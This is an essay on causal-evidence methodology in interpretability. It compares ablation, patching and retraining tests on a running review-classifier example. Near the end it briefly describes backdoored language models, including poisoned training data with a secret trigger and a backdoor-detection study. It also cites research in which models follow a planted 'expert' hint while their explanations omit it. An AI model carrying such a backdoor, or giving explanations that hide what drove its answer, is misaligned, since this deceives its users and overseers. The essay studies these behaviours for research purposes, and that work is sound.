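The weight a result deserves therefore depends on the particular intervention, and ablation doesn't always rank first. A counterfactual ablation that keeps H within its usual range is better evidence about H than a retraining experiment, but a zero ablation that pushes H far outside that range may be worse evidence than a careful edit to the review.

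### Checking for off-distribution effects

The simplest check is to measure how far the altered state is from natural ones. An experimenter can record the classifier's activity on several thousand reviews, then check whether the altered state's length, direction and distance from its nearest neighbours fall within the usual range. It is best to check the layers after H too, since a normal value for H can still create an abnormal combination. Grant and colleagues also suggest removing the part of the change that departs from nearby natural states. If the output stays the same without it, the departure was probably harmless in this context.

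Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, combine such measurements with a control position. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. They suspected that the model stored a judgement of its answer at the line break right after the answer, before the request for a rating. To test this, they disrupted the answer's words and restored the model's normal activity at one position in layer 25. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next position recovered none of it (−1.4%), although the disruption had changed the activity there by a similar amount.

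This is good evidence against general damage, which should have shown up at both positions. It is weaker evidence against a hidden pathway. If later layers barely use the control position, almost any change there will have no effect, while an abnormal signal at the line break could still have a specific effect.

The stronger steering setting used by Kumaran and colleagues produced states that were unusual in direction but not in length, although they describe all the altered states as well within the natural range. At that setting, the cosine similarity between the steered and original activity was 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of natural pairs had a similarity above 0.997 or 0.998, depending on the position. The weaker setting stayed within the range, and steering still affected confidence at half that strength, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the strongest interventions.

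The study's best control is probably a swap between questions. The researchers replaced the activity at the line break with activity from another question, matched for length. The model's confidence changed little if the other question had a similar confidence rating, but moved towards that rating if it was very different. Both swaps introduce activity from an unrelated question, so they should disrupt the model to a similar degree, and only the confidence differs. For the review classifier, the equivalent is to give H its value from another review that names the brand, then from one that doesn't. If H passes on a reaction to the name, only the second swap should lower the margin much.

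Finally, the experimenter can compare several kinds of ablation. The table gives two invented sets of margins for the disputed review.

| Replacement for H's output | Consistent results | Inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean over many reviews | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| Values from random reviews, averaged over 100 draws | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| Value under another brand name | −0.8 | 1.7 |
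| Optimal constant | −0.6 | 1.8 |

In the first set, the prediction flips even without an unusual replacement value, which supports the component clause. In the second, only zero ablation flips it, so the flip is probably an artefact of using zero. Zero-ablation results alone would not show this difference between the sets.

Methods can also disagree for other reasons. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence from steering, patching, averaging, swapping and blocking attention that activity at the line break affects confidence in Gemma. In Magistral, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring or swapping the activity there still affected confidence, but replacing it with an average had no more effect than at the control position. Information about confidence was also present throughout the written reasoning, especially near the end, and the researchers think the model could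 retrieve it from there. Redundancy like this, or self-repair, can make one ablation fail while another succeeds, even if the model reaches every state involved on its own.

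## Deciding which part of the explanation fails

Replacing the brand name and ablating H both flip the review classifier's answer, but retraining without the 40 mislabelled reviews doesn't. If we expected all three tests to flip the answer, then the explanation or another assumption behind that expectation is wrong.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early 20th century. A hypothesis leads to a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

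The prediction that removing the 40 reviews would flip the answer depended on the three clauses of the explanation and on several assumptions about the test:

- no other training data teaches the same reaction to the brand name;
- the training data contained no further copies of the 40 reviews;
- the experimenter trained enough models to see the effect through the seed noise;
- the removal changed nothing else in a way that favours "negative".

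If any one of these is false, the result is compatible with all three clauses.

The encyclopedia also describes two cases from astronomy. When Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown eighth planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to account for Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. Suggesting that other reviews taught the classifier the same thing similarly keeps an explanation by proposing something not yet found. The suggestion is a good one if somebody then finds those reviews, as with the 60 extra ones in the running example. If thorough searches keep finding nothing, it becomes more likely that the reviews, like Vulcan, don't exist.

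An explanation can always be saved by blaming the test. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan argues that this doesn't make it reasonable to do so, because a hypothesis can be logically compatible with the evidence and still not be worth believing. Deciding which part of the explanation has failed therefore requires judging which interpretations are plausible and which experiment would distinguish them.

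### Eight possible outcomes

Each of the three tests either flips the answer or doesn't, so there are eight possible outcomes. The readings in this table follow from the definitions of the three interventions and are not an established protocol. The table assumes that the experimenter has trained enough models and run matched controls. In the third column, "flips" means that the average margin falls below zero.

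| Replace the name | Ablate H | Remove the 40 reviews | Leading readings | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flips | flips | flips | All three clauses hold, or the removal flipped the answer by another route | Check whether any head in the retrained models still reacts to the name |
| flips | flips | stays | Other data taught the same thing, the 40 reviews were irrelevant, or the ablation is an artefact | Repeat the first two tests on the retrained models, and ablate H with other replacement values |
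| flips | stays | flips | The name and the reviews matter, but another head carries the reaction or backs H up | Ablate H with later parts held at their original values, then ablate it together with similar heads |
| flips | stays | stays | The name matters, but H and the reviews are each redundant or irrelevant | Find the components that carry the name's effect, then look for the data that trained them |
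| stays | flips | flips | H reacts to something else in the review, or other words make up for the missing name | Record H's activity before and after the edit |
| stays | flips | stays | H does a different job from the one proposed, or the ablation causes general damage | Ablate random heads, and find out which words activate H |
| stays | stays | flips | The reviews matter by some other route, or the name and H both have backups | Compare the retrained models' margins on unrelated reviews |
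| stays | stays | stays | The explanation is wrong, or every cause in it has a backup | Intervene on the suspected backups together, and give up the explanation if nothing changes |

Even the first row does not confirm the explanation. Removing the 40 reviews might make the retrained models more favourable to every product, which would flip this answer whether or not H had learned anything from those reviews. The last row is the least informative, partly because almost any explanation can end up there when the margin is large, so it helps to read the changes in margin alongside the table.

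### Repeating the tests on the retrained models

The running example belongs in the second row. The classifiers trained without the 40 reviews still predict "negative". To find out why, the experimenter tests them too, first replacing the brand name, then restoring it and ablating H. Here are three invented results, each starting from the retrained average of 1.7.

| What still matters after retraining | Margin with the name replaced | Margin with H ablated | Conclusion |
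|---|---|---|---|
| The name and H | −0.9 | −0.9 | Other data taught the same mechanism |
| Only the name | −0.9 | 1.6 | Another component took over |
| Neither | 1.6 | 1.6 | The prediction now has another basis |

Since 60 similar reviews remain in the data, we expect one of the first two results. The last could occur if the new classifiers gave much more weight to the word "broke". An engineer who had deleted the reviews to fix the answer would then still have the error and would no longer know its cause.

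None of these results refutes H's role in the original classifier, because they all come from classifiers that didn't make the original prediction. The component clause would be in doubt if ablating H with values resampled from other reviews didn't flip the original classifier's answer.

The comparison is only useful if the experimenter ablates the right head. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how closely heads correspond between training runs. They trained small GPT-style models of 26 designs, each up to 50 times with different seeds, and recorded how each head distributed its attention over a fixed set of prompts. For every head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs. On a scale where 1 means identical attention patterns, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was about 1.0 in the first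 layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly, and heads in the middle layers often matched best with a head in a neighbouring layer.

The search for a head that still reacts to the name should therefore match heads by behaviour, not position. Two heads in one layer can swap places without altering what the network computes, so a match in H's old layer with a different head number is not an important change. "Another component took over" should mean that the reaction has moved to a different layer, a group of heads or the neurons.

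If no single head matches, the experimenter can study the residual stream, which Bali and colleagues found to be much more stable between runs than the heads that feed into it. They used different similarity measures for the heads and the residual stream, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

Heads can move between seeds even when no data is removed, so the experimenter needs to run the same search on classifiers retrained on all the reviews. Suppose the reaction appears in a different layer in 16 of 36 classifiers trained without the 40 reviews. If it also does so in 15 of 36 classifiers trained on all the reviews, the removal probably didn't cause the move.

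### Weighing the readings by probability

When several readings fit an outcome, Bayes' rule can help compare them. It multiplies each reading's prior, which is its probability before the result was observed, by its likelihood, which is the probability of that result if the reading is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities.

For "ablation flips, removal does not", consider three readings:

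- **Necessary data:** all three clauses hold, and without the 40 reviews the classifier would have answered "positive".
- **Redundant data:** the mechanism is right, but other data teaches it too.
- **Artefact:** H played no part in the answer, and ablating it disrupted the later layers.

The likelihoods below are invented. The 0.2, for example, allows for the chance that a few noisy retrainings fail to show a flip that a larger experiment would reveal.

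| Reading | Chance that ablation flips the answer | Chance that removal does not | Likelihood of both | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary data | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Redundant data | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Artefact | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With equal priors, the new probabilities are just the likelihoods divided by their sum, 1.14.

Suppose the experimenter repeats the ablation with resampled values and the answer flips again. If the likelihoods of this are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the products become 0.162, 0.729 and 0.015, and the probabilities become 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02. The artefact is now very unlikely, but redundant data is still 4.5 times as probable as necessary data, because the second flip was equally likely under both explanations. More retraining would distinguish the two. If 36 pairs of models reduced the 0.2 likelihood to 0.01, the final probabilities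 would be 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02.

The priors matter less once the evidence is good. Someone suspicious of ablations might start with a prior of 0.6 on the artefact and 0.2 on each of the others. The original pair of results would lower the artefact's probability to 0.31, and the resampled ablation would lower it to 0.05.

A missing hypothesis can do more harm than a bad prior. For example, H may have produced the answer even though the 40 reviews contributed nothing to its reaction. This hypothesis predicts the same results as redundant data, with the same likelihood of 0.81. If we add it to the original calculation with an equal prior, each has a posterior probability of about 0.42. Of the two, only redundant data makes the data clause true, so the calculation doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether that clause is true.

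Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart an equivalence class. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. In the running example, one test that separates the hypotheses is to remove all 100 mislabelled reviews and then put back only the 40. This restores the answer "negative", so the model can learn the reaction from these reviews. Logs or checkpoints from the original run are the best evidence of whether it did.

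### When the tests share a fault

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if, under each reading, one result doesn't make the next more likely. Tests that share a fault don't meet this condition.

Suppose a bug in the ablation code disables H's entire layer. Zeroing H and resampling it would then both flip the answer, whatever H does. If a bug like this is the most likely way for the ablation to be an artefact, the chance of a second flip, given an artefact, is perhaps 0.8 rather than 0.1. The final probabilities would be 0.16, 0.72 and 0.12, almost the same as before the second ablation.

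The retrained classifiers can also share a fault. If copies of the 40 reviews remain elsewhere in the data, all 36 classifiers will have learned from them. The narrow interval would then be accurate for the effect of removing those 40 reviews, but not for the effect of removing every copy, and the 0.01 in the last calculation would be far too low.

Repeating the same test doesn't help rule out a fault that the tests share. It is better to change what they have in common, for example by using independently written code, searching for near-duplicates before retraining, or running the ablation on a head known to do nothing for this prediction. If the experimenter can't rule out a shared fault, it's safer to count the two ablations as roughly one piece of evidence.

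### Do the results have to be reconciled?

One view is that the three tests answer different questions, so there is nothing to reconcile. Joshi and colleagues make the best argument for it, although they write about a model's internal parts, not retraining. They want researchers to name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and the class of interventions that could measure it. Ablation and retraining have different estimands, so a large effect in one doesn't contradict a small effect in the other.

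The opposing view is that a claim about one mechanism has to pass every test of it, because favourable results can be misleading, even in combination. Eftekharizadeh (2026) gives an example in *What Would Falsify It?*. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a "domain expert" had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, yet their later explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh examined whether the computation behind those explanations nevertheless used the expert's choice.

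In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the model's activity that almost perfectly recovered which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95). With all three seeds, intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. However, a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so these results are weaker evidence than they would normally be.

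The two views differ on how much the clauses of the explanation have in common. All three refer to H's reaction to the brand name. If H's activity stays the same when we replace the name, there is no such reaction, and the 40 reviews can't have taught it, whatever happens after retraining. The results of different tests therefore constrain each other, so treating each as independent is too simple.

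Requiring a flip in every test is too strict, because redundant data can prevent a flip even if all three clauses are true. It is fairer to require that each clause pass a test of what it implies, and that all the tests concern the same reaction in H.

By that standard, no clause of the running example has clearly failed. The name and component clauses are well supported if H's activity follows the name and a resampled ablation still flips the answer. The data clause is incomplete because it omits the 60 other reviews, and it still needs evidence from the original run. But the additional claim that the classifier would have answered "positive" without the 40 reviews has failed.

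### Evidence standards proposed in 2026

Duhem's problem is easier to manage if researchers list their assumptions before a test fails. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers on the internal mechanisms of models rarely do this. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some of the assumptions, and four stated none explicitly. Five supported a causal claim with a good score on some measure, such as the effect of an ablation, without explaining why that score would identify the cause.

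Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which don't show what sections a paper has. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to illustrate their argument, so we can't tell from either audit how common the problem is.

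Their proposal is useful regardless of the exact numbers. Authors who make a causal claim would:

1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that connects the experiment to the claim;
3. list the assumptions, with reasons for believing them;
4. test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

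If a report on the review classifier had listed the assumption "no other training data teaches this reaction", readers would have known to check it when the removal test had so little effect. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such lists could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

Eftekharizadeh goes further and fixes the controls and decision rules in advance. The study split its questions into three groups, for developing the methods, settling the remaining choices and running a single final test. It chose where in the network to intervene without looking at what the intervention did there. If researchers try one method after another until something works, the success is poor evidence. This is easy to do with a combined explanation, because a researcher can choose among many heads, several replacement values and several ways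 to edit the review. An advance plan for the running example would specify the replacement for H, the number of seeds and the change in margin that would count against each clause.

The plan should also specify controls that lack only the proposed cause. Forty random reviews are a reasonable control for the removal test, but 40 mislabelled reviews of a different brand are better because they contain the same number of labelling errors and differ mainly in the brand. If removing them lowers the margin just as much, the drop probably comes from labelling errors in general rather than anything the classifier learned about this brand.

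Setting rules in advance also makes it harder to hide problems with a successful result. In a fourth model, one of Eftekharizadeh's interventions passed its control, but the intervention and the control had changed the model's activity by different amounts. The paper reports both the pass and this problem, and does not change the criterion.

Under the same rules, a failed control supports only "not established", since the influence might run through a part of the network that the experiment didn't touch. This is sensible for component interventions but too cautious for a well-run removal test, because training without the 40 reviews cuts every route from them to the answer. If the interval for the effect of removing them is narrow and close to zero, it limits their total effect on the average prediction, given the rest of the data.

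Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the uncertainty of the measurements themselves. Researchers first declare which inputs and interventions their average covers, and express each result as a score between 0 and 1. They then calculate an interval that remains valid even if they check the results repeatedly and stop whenever they like, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow. The simplest version is for a number of runs, *n*, fixed in advance:

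interval = average score ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Suppose we replace H's values with values from 100 random reviews, and 90 of the replacements flip the answer. The formula gives 0.90 ± 0.14, so at least 76% of all such replacements should flip it. If we had picked H because it looked best among 144 heads, we would divide δ by 144 to correct for the search, and the lower limit would fall to 69%.

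The uncertainty comes only from having tried 100 values and not all of them, so it disappears if the explanation concerns one particular replacement.

Whether an explanation passes or fails can depend on the interventions declared for the test. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of a digit classifier kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped unit values between images and checked whether the original and simplified classifiers still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the simplified version is faithful therefore means little unless it includes the swapping rate.

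An interval that takes account of how much the scores vary can provide such guarantees with fewer runs. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, it took 102 runs to establish that restoring the circuit recovered at least 90% of the normal behaviour, compared with 1,875 using the simpler method. Asiaee is clear that this improves the estimate without showing that the researcher has identified the right causal structure. If the ablation itself is misleading, a more precise measurement of its effect will be misleading too.

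### Testing the rules on planted causes

The likelihoods in the probability calculation were invented, but experimenters could measure them. They could deliberately build 40 classifiers with redundant data, run the tests on each and count how often ablation flips the answer and removal does not. If this happened in 33 of the 40, the likelihood would be about 0.83. Repeating this for each of the other readings would show how often the outcome table leads to the wrong one. These measurements require models in which experimenters have planted the causes of the predictions.

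*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) planted causes of wrong answers in the training data. It took 20 answers to factual questions, such as "Italy", and changed each to a consistent falsehood, such as "Canada", in half of its training examples. A model trained on these might say that a cheese comes from Canada, and also that an Italian businessman died there, although no training example contained that second claim. *DATE-LM* selected new questions that the model answered with the planted falsehood five times out of five. It then tested whether attribution methods could find the false training examples, removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered answer, and retrained the model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

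| How the method ranks training examples | Planted examples found in the top 50 | False answers after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shared keywords (BM25) | 31% | 27% |
| Similar internal activity | 63% | 20% |
| Similar gradient direction | 63% | 1% |
| Similar gradient direction, adjusted for the optimiser (LESS) | 49% | 23% |
| Gradient dot product | 23% | 33% |

Two of the methods found the planted examples equally often, but removing their top-ranked examples had very different effects. A method can therefore find planted data without finding the data whose removal changes the answer. The methods may also rank different planted examples first, since the top ten are only a small part of the top 50.

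Without a control that removes random examples, only the differences between methods in the last column are informative. Jiao and colleagues selected only questions to which the original model gave the false answer, so the starting rate was 100% by design, and some of those answers might have disappeared after any retraining. Even the differences are uncertain, because the averages are over repeated answers and not over several retrainings.

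DATE-LM plants a data cause but leaves the component unknown. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) planted both in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, using a method they call example-tied dropout. Some neurons were always active, and each training image also had its own small set of neurons that switched on only when the classifier trained on that image. This encouraged the network to store whatever was peculiar to an image, such as a wrong label, in neurons they had chosen beforehand.

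Switching off all these image-specific neurons after training reduced the classifiers' accuracy on the wrong labels from almost 100% to 0.1% for MNIST digits and 3.1% for CIFAR-10 photographs. On correctly labelled training images, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points for MNIST and about 9 for CIFAR-10. Many of the correctly labelled images that the classifiers now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, and the classifiers had probably memorised these too.

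A design like this could test the outcome table. The experimenter would give two copies of an image the same wrong label but assign them different neurons, creating a redundant cause with both parts in known locations. The table should then let the experimenter identify the redundancy from the test results alone.

Maini and colleagues also combined a data intervention with a component intervention in ordinary networks. They reset one layer to its initial state, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network still gave the memorised wrong labels almost every time, so the other layers must already have contained what it needed to produce them. If the wrong labels disappear, we can't conclude that the layer was essential, because it may have settled into a different solution. For one layer of an MNIST network, accuracy on the wrong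 labels rose above 70% during the retraining but ended below 10%.

Backdoored models most closely match the structure of a combined explanation. An attacker adds poisoned training examples so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a secret trigger. The attacker knows the data cause (the poisoned examples) and the input cause (the trigger), and a researcher can try to find the component that connects them.

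Such planted causes may be unusually easy to detect, though. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2024". In the final layer, inputs with the trigger formed a cluster far from normal inputs. When the researchers added two backdoors with triggers different from the attacker's, these clustered close to the attacker's backdoor. Their method deliberately pulls the two new backdoors together, but its objective didn't include the attacker's. The evidence comes partly from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

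An ordinary classifier's reaction to a brand name probably doesn't stand out the way a backdoor does. The reaction may share heads and neurons with reactions to many other words, so a rule that works on backdoors could fail on it. Planting several backdoors in one model to save money is also risky, because they may not remain separate causes. A fairer test would plant something closer to the natural case, such as 40 mislabelled reviews among thousands of ordinary ones, and vary how many other reviews reinforce the same association.
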